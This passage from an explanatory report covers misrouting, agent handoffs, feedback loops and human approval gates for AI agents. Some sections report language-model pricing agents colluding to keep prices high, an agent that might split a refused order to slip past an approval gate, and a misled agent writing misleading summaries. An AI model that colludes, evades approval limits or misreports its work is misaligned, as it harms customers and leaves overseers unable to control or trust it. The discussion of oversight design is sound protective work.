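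AWS does not say how many customers switched or how much they saved. The copies fell behind the original during the outage and caught up only at 2:32 am, so a shop that switched might have been missing its latest orders and sold the same item twice. Most shops would accept that risk to stay open. Automatic switching makes sense here because the shop can prepare the copy in advance and return to the original later. The load balancers, by contrast, were removing servers from a system that was already short of them.

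### Claims, tickets and tasks

A router that assigns work to people can go wrong much less visibly. Suppose the insurer's manager lowers the penalty for the general desk from five to two to clear a backlog at the property desk, and forgets to raise it again. The router now sends water-damage claims to the general desk whenever the wait there is more than two days shorter. The waits become more even, which looks like an improvement. Staff at the property desk don't notice the missing claims because they weren't expecting them, and staff at the general desk have no reason to think the claims belong elsewhere. If the router misdirects 50 claims a day, about 750 will have gone to the wrong desk if customers start to complain after three weeks.

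A router that learns from results could make this worse. If it treats a quickly closed claim as a success, and the general desk closes claims quickly because it does not investigate them properly, the router will send that desk more claims.

In a more serious case, new health record software at hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs sent some orders for medical care to an "unknown queue" from October 2020. The software was not an AI agent. The department's inspector general (VA OIG, 2023) found that thousands of orders had gone to the queue without the knowledge of the staff who placed them. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Patient safety issues with VA Cerner EHR caused harm to veterans*, users learned of the queue only a year after the software's launch. In December 2021 the department rated the problem as frequent, of major severity and "very difficult to detect".

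Reviewers linked the queue to 149 cases of patient harm, of which the VA Office of Inspector General (OIG) lists two as major and 52 as moderate. In June 2022 the official in charge told the inspector general that the repair work was complete, but OIG staff had checked the queue that morning and disagreed.

Anthropic had a similar problem with its own servers. According to its *A postmortem of three recent issues*, on 5 August 2025 its system began sending about 0.8 per cent of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for a forthcoming version that could take much longer inputs. On 29 August a change to load balancing began to increase the number of misrouted requests. The error peaked on 31 August at 16 per cent of requests (InfoQ, 2025). Many users still had normal results, and two unrelated faults in late August produced different symptoms, so the complaints did not point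 to a single cause.

One inexpensive safeguard is to compare what enters a router with what comes out. The SEC criticised Knight for not doing this. Knight's router sent out millions of orders in response to 212, and a comparison would have revealed the fault almost at once. A hospital could compare the orders its doctors place with the orders its clinics receive. But such a comparison would not have caught Anthropic's fault, because the misdirected requests still reached a server. Someone would have had to check whether each request had reached the right server. At an error rate of 0.8 per cent, a person checking requests at random would need to look at 125, on average, to find the first mistake.

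### Handoffs between agents

When agents pass work to one another, the conditions attached to it can get lost. Suppose a manager allows an agent to pay a claim of up to £5,000 once a surveyor has confirmed the cause of the damage. The agent passes the claim to a second agent with the summary "approved up to £5,000", and the second agent pays £4,800 without waiting for the surveyor. The payment fits the summary, but the manager never agreed to it. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each new agent only a subset of its parent's permissions, but that would not prevent this payment if the permissions limit the amount without requiring the surveyor's confirmation.

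Small losses of information add up over a chain of agents. If a claim has four conditions, and each summary has a 95 per cent chance of preserving each condition, the chance that all four survive five handoffs is only 36 per cent. If the last agent reads the original file instead, and notices each condition with the same reliability, it finds all four 81 per cent of the time, however many agents handled the claim before.

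A router can also send work to someone who lacks the authority to complete it. If a £5,000 claim goes to someone who can approve only £2,000, that person has to pass it on. If the wait at each desk is four days, a claim transferred three times before it reaches the right person waits an extra 12 days.

*The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) treats these losses as a transaction cost, like the costs of search and bargaining that Coase identified. For each step in the agents' work, it adds up six components: computing and delay, handoff, information lost in summarising, drift in meaning, checking, and governance. Adding an agent is worthwhile only if the gains from specialisation, working in parallel, diversity and checking exceed the extra costs.

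Liu compared seven ways of organising agents on 8,000 simulated tasks and examined records of real agents doing work such as software repair and legal review. Arrangements that copied human teams and committees often did worse when they added handoffs that lost information. Those where agents worked from a shared record did better. The result is plausible, but it follows partly from how Liu scored the arrangements. The score divides quality and the chance of success by a term that grows with cost, and cost includes handoffs, so an arrangement with more handoffs scores lower even if its work is equally good. A shared record can also preserve a mistake that every later agent will read.

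The insurer can require all its own agents to read the original claim file. This is harder when the work goes to another company's agents, outside what Reid and colleagues call singular governance. For instance, if the insurer's agent sends a repair job to a builder's agent, the insurer may not be allowed to share the customer's full file, so the builder's agent has to work from a summary. The insurer can still keep the surveyor's condition in its own payment system, which the builder's agent cannot bypass.

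## Reaction: automated systems responding to one another

When one shop's program changes its price in response to a competitor's, the competitor's program may respond to the new price. This is feedback, in which each system's output becomes another's input. A small error can grow each time it goes round, until somebody notices.

Feedback makes delay more expensive. In the earlier example of the faulty ordering agent, each wrong order cost £200, so halving the intervention time halved the loss. With feedback, later errors are larger than earlier ones, so most of the damage can come in the last few rounds.

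### The $23 million book

In spring 2011 a member of Michael Eisen's biology lab looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook that had gone out of print. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how he watched the two sellers' prices and worked out their rules. Once a day they updated as follows:

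profnath's price = 0.9983 × bordeebook's price

bordeebook's price = 1.270589 × profnath's price

Eisen guessed that profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. He thought bordeebook probably had no copy and planned to buy profnath's if a customer ordered one, so it had to charge more.

Each round raised the price by about 27 per cent (0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268). A book that started at $100 would cost $1,078 after 10 rounds, $48,400 after 26 and $23.4 million after 52. The actual price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97, still 1.27 times as much.

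If somebody had noticed after 26 days instead of 52, the price would have been only about 0.2 per cent of its later level. If the programs had updated every minute, the rise would have taken less than an hour.

Either rule works well against a competitor with a fixed price. If bordeebook had always charged $100, profnath would have charged $99.83 and stayed there. A test of one program by itself would therefore have found nothing wrong. Together, the two programs would have pushed the price up if bordeebook's markup was anything above 0.17 per cent.

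Either seller could have ended the spiral by setting a maximum price. The mistake was fairly harmless, because hardly anyone will pay millions for a textbook. Two programs that kept undercutting each other would have done more damage, because customers would have bought the books at the low prices.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices dropped by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

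Markets were already nervous about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500. The company used a program that aimed to make its sales 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts using a mix of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time.

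High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell rapidly and hold most positions only briefly, probably bought the first contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, while trading nearly 140,000 in all. Their trading raised the volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) attributes the crash to this loop.

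A simplified calculation shows how a rule to sell 9 per cent of trading volume can make a program's sales keep growing. It assumes that other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute. If each contract the program sells goes straight to a buyer who keeps it, the program settles at about 989 sales a minute. If traders resell each contract five times first, every sale adds six trades to the volume, and the program settles at about 1,957. With 11 resales, every sale adds 12 trades, and 9 per cent of 12 is more than one, so each sale leads to more than one further sale and the program sells more every minute.

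By 2:45 traders were buying and selling heavily, but hardly anyone wanted to keep what they bought. In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Standing offers to buy E-minis had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of that morning's level. The price fell 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted E-mini trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that traders could still submit, change and cancel orders during the halt, but no trades took place. The exchange then set a new starting price by auction. Prices steadied and soon began to rise. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51 and sold over half of its contracts after the pause, but its selling no longer pushed the price down once buyers had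 returned.

Individual shares had a second crisis. Many trading firms' systems stopped automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for faulty data or a disaster. Each stop protected the firm that made it, but together the stops removed many of the market's buyers, whereas the exchange's pause stopped buying and selling together. Some firms went back to manual trading but could handle only a few securities, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

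Some orders could then be matched only with placeholder quotes, which firms post far from the market price to meet their obligation to always quote a price. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50, according to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016). After the close, the exchanges and the industry's own regulator agreed to cancel over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from the 2:40 price. They chose the 60 per cent threshold after the trades had taken place, and many traders complained that not knowing which trades would stand made them less willing to trade.

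### Disputes over the cause

In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders. In a settlement announced by the CFTC (2016), Sarao admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010, and faced penalties of over $38 million. His admission does not show that the crash would have been avoided without him. Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that he caused it. They examined every order in the E-mini market and found that orders far from the current price, like his, had almost no effect on later prices. Their results fit the official account of a large sale in an already strained market.

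Aldrich and colleagues are less sure that the five-second pause ended the crash. As prices fell, public reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 had become increasingly delayed. Shortly after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds, when the rules required the trades to be labelled as late. The recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders might have returned because they could tell which prices were old, although the researchers call this finding preliminary and accept that the pause may also have been necessary. The official report did not consider data delays a primary cause of the crash.

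The role of high-frequency traders is also disputed. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts and found that the relationship between their trading and prices did not change during the crash. Together the accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. This indicates that they did not behave unusually, but the same behaviour can be harmless on a quiet day and make a fall worse when buyers are scarce. The official report drew partly on an early version of this research, so the two sources are not fully independent.

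### How faster repricing can raise prices

Automated reactions can also do harm when nothing malfunctions. Brown and MacKay argue in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2019) that a shop repricing more often than its competitors can raise everyone's prices without any agreement among them.

Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them nothing. At equal prices each sells 10 units a day, and every £1 difference in price moves one daily sale from the dearer shop to the cheaper one. If one shop charges p and the other charges q, the first shop's daily profit is p(10 − p + q), which is highest when p = (10 + q)/2. When both set prices at the same time, each charges £10 and earns £100 a day.

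Now let one shop reprice every hour and the other once a week. The slow shop knows that whatever price p it picks, the fast shop will soon charge (10 + p)/2. If the slow shop cuts its price by £1, the fast shop cuts its own by 50p, so the cut wins only half as many customers as before. Ignoring the hour before the fast shop responds, the slow shop's profit is:

p(10 − p + (10 + p)/2) = p(15 − p/2)

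| | Slow shop's price | Fast shop's price | Slow shop's profit | Fast shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both price at the same time | £10 | £10 | £100 | £100 |
| One reprices faster | £15 | £12.50 | £112.50 | £156.25 |

Customers pay 34 per cent more in total. The example exaggerates the effect, because its customers always buy, whatever the price. But in Brown and MacKay's general model, the fast firm also usually has lower prices and higher profits than the slow one, and both charge more than they would if they priced simultaneously. In a letter to the UK's competition authority, MacKay and Brown describe the slower firms as giving up on price competition. The slow shop also gains, so it may have little reason to catch up.

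Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices of allergy medicines from five large US online retailers between April 2018 and October 2019. Two retailers could change a price within an hour, one changed prices daily, and two changed them once a week, early on Sundays. The fast retailers responded to the slow ones. When one of the weekly retailers changed a price, the fastest retailer changed its price for the same product about 0.8 more times than its usual 5.7 over the next three days.

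The daily retailer charged about 10 per cent more than the fastest retailer for identical products, and the weekly retailers charged about 30 per cent more. This fits the model, but the fastest retailer may also have had lower costs, or customers who compared prices more carefully. Brown and MacKay therefore fitted a model of demand to the data and simulated what would happen if all five retailers set their prices simultaneously. They estimate that the differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5 per cent and profits by 10 per cent. These estimates depend on how well the demand model describes shoppers.

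Software is only part of what makes a retailer slow to change its prices. Brown and MacKay note that frequent price changes may conflict with a retailer's marketing or complicate its stock management, so it would probably have to reorganise before it could keep up with faster rivals.

### Language-model agents that set prices

Fast reactions can also support tacit collusion, in which competitors keep prices high without an agreement because each expects the others to punish a price cut. Suppose two sellers each earn £100 a day at a high price. If one cuts its price slightly, it earns nearly £200 a day until the other responds. A price war then reduces both to £20 a day for a week, which costs the seller that cut first £560. The cut is worth making if the other seller takes a week to respond, because it gains nearly £700 before the price war, but not if the other responds within an hour, because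 it then gains only about £4.

Fish and colleagues tested whether language-model agents behave like this. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that their agents reached prices above the competitive level without any instruction to collude. The agents tended to raise or lower prices after a competitor did the same. Small changes to the prompt strongly affected how high prices went. Agents wrote more about keeping prices up under one prompt and more about undercutting under another. To test whether this written reasoning affected prices, the researchers implanted text in it and reran the experiment from that point. Implanted reasoning about undercutting led to lower prices.

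Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used a harder test in which two sellers offer identical goods and whoever charges less gets every customer. Any price well above cost invites the other seller to undercut it, so prices should fall almost to cost. They first ran seven conventional learning programs against each other and against copies of themselves, for 10 million rounds. Prices ended near cost in 25 of the 28 pairings, but programs that learned only from their own results often needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to get there.

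Language-model agents adapted much faster, and their prices depended on how the seller had set them up. When two competing agents each read the recent history, including the other's prices, and chose a price every round, they kept prices well above cost. Prices moved towards cost when each agent instead read a summary of its own profits and, only once every 25 rounds, chose a set of probabilities from which software drew each round's price.

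The two arrangements differed in what the agents read and produced as well as in how often they decided, so the comparison doesn't show that agents compete harder when they decide less often. Bichler and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the price history. An agent that can read its competitor's past prices can easily recognise and maintain a high price, whereas an agent that reads only profits tends to lower its price after a high one fails.

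In some mixed markets, one agent held a high price while the other learned to charge just below it. The first agent occasionally cut its price to win back customers, then raised it again. Both agents' prices kept changing but stayed above cost. A regulator who examined only the model and the prompt could miss this pattern, because the information an agent receives and how often it decides also affect prices.

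In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), simply telling agents to avoid tacit collusion, without explaining how, brought prices down to about $1.03 to $1.05, which was close to cost and below the level that one-off competition would predict. The instruction is easy to add, but a seller who profits from high prices has little reason to add it.

### Agents built on the same model

Agents built on the same model may also make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose 100 firms use agents to manage their investments, and each agent has a 1 per cent chance of misreading a news story as a reason to sell everything. If the errors are independent, one agent sells on average, and the chance that ten or more sell is less than one in a million. If all 100 use the same model and prompt, and always respond alike, there is a 1 per cent chance that they all sell at once. The average number of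 mistakes is the same in both cases, but the market can absorb one seller much more easily than 100.

The experiments give this worry some support. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, pairs of equally patient agents kept prices high, and differences between the agents generally weakened the collusion. But pairing a large model with a small one did little to reduce it, and could even make it easier because the small model followed the large one's prices. In the freight simulation described earlier, agents built on the same model crowded onto one carrier, but mixing models from different companies had no clear effect.

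Identical systems do not always act together in a harmful way. Bichler and colleagues paired each of seven conventional programs with a copy of itself, and six of them drove prices down to near cost. The exception was a program called UCB, whose two copies kept prices 93 per cent of the way from cost to the maximum. UCB competed normally with five of the six other programs, which suggests that pairing it with itself caused the problem.

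These results come from simulations, so they give little indication of how often shared models cause trouble in real markets. Systems can also act together without sharing a model, as they did in the flash crash. The trading firms had their own software and limits, but prices fell far enough to cross many of those limits at once.

### When fast reaction steadies a system

A fast reaction helps when it counters a change without overcorrecting. Suppose a warehouse is 100 units short, and an agent orders half the remaining shortage every hour, with immediate delivery. The shortage falls to 50, then 25, then 12.5. If five agents each respond to the same shortage, they order 250 units and leave a surplus of 150. If each then returns half the surplus, 375 units go back and the warehouse is 225 short. The imbalance grows by 50% each round.

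If a system corrects a share g of an error in each round, the remaining error is:

next error = (1 − g) × current error

The error shrinks to zero if g is between 0 and 2, although above 1 it alternates between shortage and surplus as it shrinks. One agent has a g of 0.5, but the five together have a g of 2.5, so the error grows. Each agent would pass a test on its own, as each bookseller's program would have.

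Old information has the same effect as extra agents. If the stock record updates only every five hours, a single agent reads "100 short" five times and orders 250 units. A faster agent would order more before the next update. The warehouse can fix this by updating the record more often, by counting orders already placed, or by making the agent wait for new data.

Arbitrage is a fast reaction that normally steadies share prices. A trader buys where the price is low and sells where it is high, which brings the two prices closer together. Menkveld (2017) explains that arbitrage lets a large seller in one market reach buyers in others. When it breaks down, the seller has only local buyers, and a crash becomes more likely. According to INSEAD Knowledge, prices on different exchanges had diverged just before the flash crash, and the shares whose arbitrage broke down first were the first to crash.

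The order of events fits the idea that arbitrage was holding prices together, though the same stress could have disrupted first arbitrage and then prices. The official report suggests that E-mini prices were falling so fast that arbitrageurs were unable or unwilling to buy enough futures. They had to buy futures in one market and sell shares in another, and a sudden price change between the two trades could turn an expected profit into a loss.

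## Approval and escalation to people

An approval gate holds selected actions until a person allows or refuses each one, so an agent cannot take those actions faster than the firm's managers decide. The firm then depends on that person to read each request properly and answer in time, and both become harder as agents send more requests.

### Inside an approval gate

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) describes a gate for a purchasing agent. When the agent is about to create a purchase order of at least €50,000, the gate suspends the order and passes it to the procurement managers, who have 600 seconds to approve, refuse or change it. Software can read both the action and the amount from the order itself, so nobody has to judge whether the order looks risky to trigger the gate. Besanson derives the gate from the EU AI Act's duty of human oversight, which Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating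 AI Agents*, consider ill-suited to agents.

The managers decide from a case file, so a poor file can make the approval gate ineffective. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, the approval request did not tell users enough to make a decision. For instance, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but the script can contain anything. Long files also cause problems. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who reviewed a detailed list of an agent's steps missed small errors that had a large effect.

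The manufacturer's overpriced orders would have looked normal in a file that gave only the vendor and the price. A list of the vendors the agent had excluded, with its reasons, would have exposed the planted instruction. The firm should build this list from its own records where it can, because a misled agent may write a misleading summary. For a similar reason, the automated reviewer described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* does not see the coding agent's own explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision.

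If a manager changes the order, Besanson's gate checks the new version again before sending it. If a manager refuses, the agent makes a new plan. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that tools distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Otherwise an agent might split a refused €60,000 order into two orders of €30,000, neither of which would trigger the gate.

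While it waits, the agent can pause or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. If nobody answers within the 600 seconds, Besanson's gate refuses the order and ends the agent's run. Approving by default would let orders through whenever the managers were too busy to read them, which is when a gate matters most. But the online shop that loses £1,000 a minute without its database would stay closed if a gate refused the switch to a copy, so a firm has to choose the default separately for each kind of action.

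Claude Code needs human approval less often because an automated reviewer decides on its requests first. After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to ask a person. If it is running where nobody can answer, the program shuts down.

### Time in the queue

Requests that arrive while the reviewer is busy have to wait. For a single reviewer, the average time from a request's arrival to the decision is:

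average time = 1/(μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of cases the reviewer can handle per hour and λ is the number that arrive per hour. The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and that review times vary, with many short reviews and a few long ones. At three minutes a case, μ is 20.

| Cases arriving per hour | Average time to a decision | Share taking over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 minutes | 19% |
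| 16 | 15 minutes | 51% |
| 18 | 30 minutes | 72% |
| 19 | 1 hour | 85% |
| 20 | no stable average | – |

A reviewer who receives 16 cases an hour is busy 80 per cent of the time. Three more cases an hour quadruple the average time from a case's arrival to its decision, because the reviewer then has very little spare time to work off a backlog, and at 20 cases an hour the reviewer has none.

With Besanson's ten-minute limit, the gate could refuse up to half of the orders at 16 an hour because nobody had reached them in time. The true share would be lower, since each refusal shortens the queue for the remaining orders. If a second reviewer took cases from the same queue, the average time at 19 cases an hour would fall from an hour to just under four minutes.

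A few long cases can also cause long waits. *Queue & AI* (2026) models teams that check an AI system's work and redo what it got wrong. The system can reduce the average human time per task and still increase the average wait, because repairs take much longer than checks. Suppose that 95 per cent of the 16 hourly cases take one minute and the other 5 per cent take 30. The average time per case falls from three minutes to 2.45, but the average wait before a review starts rises from 12 minutes to nearly 18.

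### Choosing an escalation threshold

An action is worth escalating if the loss that a review would prevent is greater than the cost of the review and the delay:

chance the action is wrong × chance the reviewer catches it × loss if wrong > cost of review + cost of delay

Suppose an order has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong and a wrong order costs £200, so the expected loss is £4. Three minutes of a reviewer's time at £40 an hour cost £2, and a 15-minute wait costs £1 if delay costs £4 an hour. The review therefore costs £3. It is worthwhile if the reviewer catches every error, which saves £4 on average. If the reviewer catches only half, the saving is £2 and the firm should let the order through without review. If a wrong order would cost £10,000, even the weaker reviewer is worth using when one order in 1,000 is wrong, because the average saving is £5.

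The £1 covers only the order's own wait, but every escalated order also delays others. If the firm lowers its threshold so that 19 cases an hour arrive instead of 16, the total cost of delay rises from £16 an hour to £76, or £20 for each extra case. An extra case with an expected loss of £10 costs more to review than the review could save. The threshold therefore depends on how many reviewers the firm has.

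Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applied similar reasoning to 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. The penalty was 50 points for letting through an action that should have been blocked, 5 for letting through one that needed approval, and 1 for interrupting a person over a safe action. A language model scored each action's risk, but it separated safe from dangerous actions so poorly that escalating almost everything gave the lowest total penalty.

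That policy looked worse once Turan simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer made no errors in the first 25 reviews, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further review, until reliability reached a minimum of 20 per cent. When the agent escalated everything, 57 per cent of dangerous actions got through, compared with 42 per cent when it escalated 64 per cent of actions. An attacker could also exploit the fatigue by hiding a malicious request among 50 routine ones. This worked 40 per cent of the time if the agent escalated 88 per cent of its routine actions, and never if it escalated 26 per cent.

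Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the assumed fatigue, not from measuring people. The costs and risk labels are also matters of judgement. When Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three reviewers, the "pragmatic" one called 87 of them safe and the "cautious" one only 45.

### What happens to reviewers

Reviewers miss errors even before they are tired. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output instead of checking it independently. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes had a silent defect, one that passed the automated checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, while remaining highly confident. Many did check the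 code, but their checks were too general to reveal the defect. A wrong purchase order is usually a silent defect too, because it looks like any other order.

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many requests. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which ask permission to run commands or change files. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that approval defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 people who answered their survey questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skimmed them and 20.6 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away.

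Usage data support the same conclusion. Claude Code's users approved 93 per cent of permission requests according to figures Anthropic gave when it introduced automated review, and 97 per cent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). High approval rates are weak evidence of fatigue, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. It is more telling that the same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented. They may simply have stronger opinions about plans than about commands, but they evidently do not approve everything an agent shows them.

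Many users turn approval off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests disabled, and 62 per cent of users have at some point disabled them or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent approve everything in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent, so some of them have probably stopped approving actions in advance and instead watch the agent and step in.

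*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that until OpenAI added automated review in April 2026, users of its coding agent Codex had to choose between frequent approval requests and giving the agent full access without oversight.

The best direct measurement of attention comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. By the threshold calculation above, a reviewer who catches 13.6 per cent of errors would cost £3 and save 54 pence on the £200 order.

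Anthropic published this result to explain why it was making automated review the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual review was weak. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where they had little to lose. But they knew they were being evaluated, which would normally make people more careful, and the commands were not subtle.

Reviewers do much better in some settings. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreaching ones. However, they had only 18 requests to answer, and more than a third should have been refused, whereas Anthropic's testers met one bad request among many good ones. Real approval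 queues are probably more like Anthropic's test.

### Keeping the load within capacity

Oversight saturation can begin long before anything visibly fails. Reid and colleagues therefore advise organisations to set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, with separate limits for different levels of risk. They suggest tracking the age of queued requests, each reviewer's approvals per hour, the time each review takes and how often reviewers overrule the agent. A reviewer whose time per case falls from three minutes to 20 seconds is more likely to have stopped reading than to have become quicker.

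Reid and colleagues suggest slowing the agents down, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers when the load exceeds the limit. If a firm sets the limit at 16 cases an hour and its agents start sending 24, it can add a reviewer. If it keeps to one reviewer, it has to slow the agents by a third or pause enough of them to remove eight cases an hour, and either choice reduces its output somewhat.

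*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) makes a related proposal for documents, in which an institution limits the hours its reviewers spend each week. If cases are harder than expected, the reviewers finish fewer instead of reading each one less carefully. The backlog may still grow, but managers can see it and openly choose what to leave unreviewed, a choice nobody makes when everyone just reviews faster.

Reid and colleagues also recommend sorting requests by risk, so that automated rules handle minor, reversible actions and people review those that are irreversible, unusual or likely to have a large effect. Reviewers need the power to refuse a single request, pause a workflow or take away an agent's access. Organisations should keep some decisions entirely for people, who might otherwise lose the skill to judge an agent's work.

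An organisation can test whether reviewers are paying attention by planting requests it knows are wrong and counting how many they catch. Suppose it plants 20 and sets a pass mark of 16. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of errors will pass about 96 per cent of the time, while one who catches half will pass less than 1 per cent. If one request in 50 is a plant, a reviewer handling 16 cases an hour will need about 63 hours to see all 20, so the test takes roughly eight working days. The system must never carry out a planted request, even if a reviewer approves it.

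A reviewer may catch crude planted errors and still miss subtler errors. Reid and colleagues suggest also using real past cases that someone has judged again with plenty of time. Comparing those judgements with the ones reviewers make under normal pressure indicates what kinds of error get through review.

### Reserving approval for the actions that need it

The obvious objection to approval is that it removes the reason for using agents. Dave Chatterjee writes in *The Agentic Governance Gap* (2026), published by the operations research association INFORMS, that organisations adopt agents specifically to remove the human bottleneck. Anthropic found that, among business customers, people who used automated review completed about 25 per cent more code changes, although the keenest developers may have been the first to adopt it.

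Chatterjee gives the usual reply that only irreversible, costly or novel actions need a person's approval. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company applies this to its own use of Codex, where low-risk everyday actions go ahead and higher-risk ones stop for review. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Claude Code made 84 per cent fewer approval requests when it could act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little damage.

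The reply holds only while the share of escalated orders stays small. The ordering agent from earlier examples places 1,200 orders an hour. If 1 per cent of them go to a single reviewer who takes three minutes each, the reviewer gets 12 cases an hour, and each takes 7.5 minutes on average, including the wait. Averaged over all 1,200 orders, the delay is 4.5 seconds, so the agent keeps nearly all its speed. But if 1.6 per cent of orders are escalated, 19.2 cases arrive each hour and the average time per case rises to 75 minutes. A firm that relies on escalating few orders therefore has to monitor that share closely.

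People seem to pay attention at important moments. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised agents on websites designed to manipulate users. They tended to follow the agent's path and overlook other things on the page, but they almost always examined its actions when it explicitly asked them to, for example before placing an order. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6 per cent of respondents said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

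Yan's experiment is less encouraging. A second group saw only the ten actions that a model had escalated, including all seven that nobody had requested. They blocked 53.9 per cent of those seven, no better than the group asked to approve every action. A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They answered 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but blocked only about 40 per cent of the unrequested actions, mostly because they approved the others when asked.

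Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether fewer requests would help someone who answers hundreds a day. Some approvals were arguably not mistakes, since one of the unrequested actions was buying $12 of travel insurance, which a traveller might well want. But 29 people had rules that referred the permanent deletion of an old timesheet to them, and 17 of them allowed it. Under the reply's approach, a person would still decide on irreversible actions like this one.

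The firm also has to recognise which actions are risky. Yan built a classifier that sorted software tools by their consequences, using only the tools' descriptions. In a test of rules meant to block whole categories of action, the classifier let through 14 per cent of the tools in those categories. If a firm relies on such a classifier to decide which actions need approval, even attentive reviewers will never see the ones it misses.

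Harm can also come from actions that are each minor. None of the manufacturer's forty orders was large, and after the first few, buying from that vendor was no longer new. A gate that checked each order separately would have let them all through. If every order was for the full 50,000 rupees, a second trigger for spending more than 200,000 rupees a month with any one vendor would have sent the fifth order to a manager.

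## Limits set before the agent acts

Managers decide once on a monthly trigger for spending with one vendor, and software then applies it to every order. Suppose four managers spend five hours each agreeing what a purchasing agent may buy. If the agent places 10,000 orders under their rule, their 20 hours work out to about seven seconds per order, and no order has to wait. Reviewing each order for three minutes would take 500 hours.

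The managers can still consult people and hear objections before the agent starts. But they never see the individual orders, so the result depends on how well the managers foresaw those orders.

### From an approval table to a mandate

Many firms already have a table of who may approve what. One line might let a buyer purchase workshop consumables from approved suppliers at a reasonable price, up to £500 an order. A buyer can apply that line with some judgement, but software needs each term as a value it can compare with the order.

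| Term | Version for a buyer | Version for software |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Buy workshop consumables | Item code is on a list of 300 |
| Price range | A reasonable price | Unit price is at most 10% above the last price paid |
| Order limit | Up to £500 | Total with tax and delivery is at most £500 |
| Counterparties | Approved suppliers | Supplier number is on the register |
| Total budget | Within the department's budget | This order plus all others this month comes to at most £5,000 |
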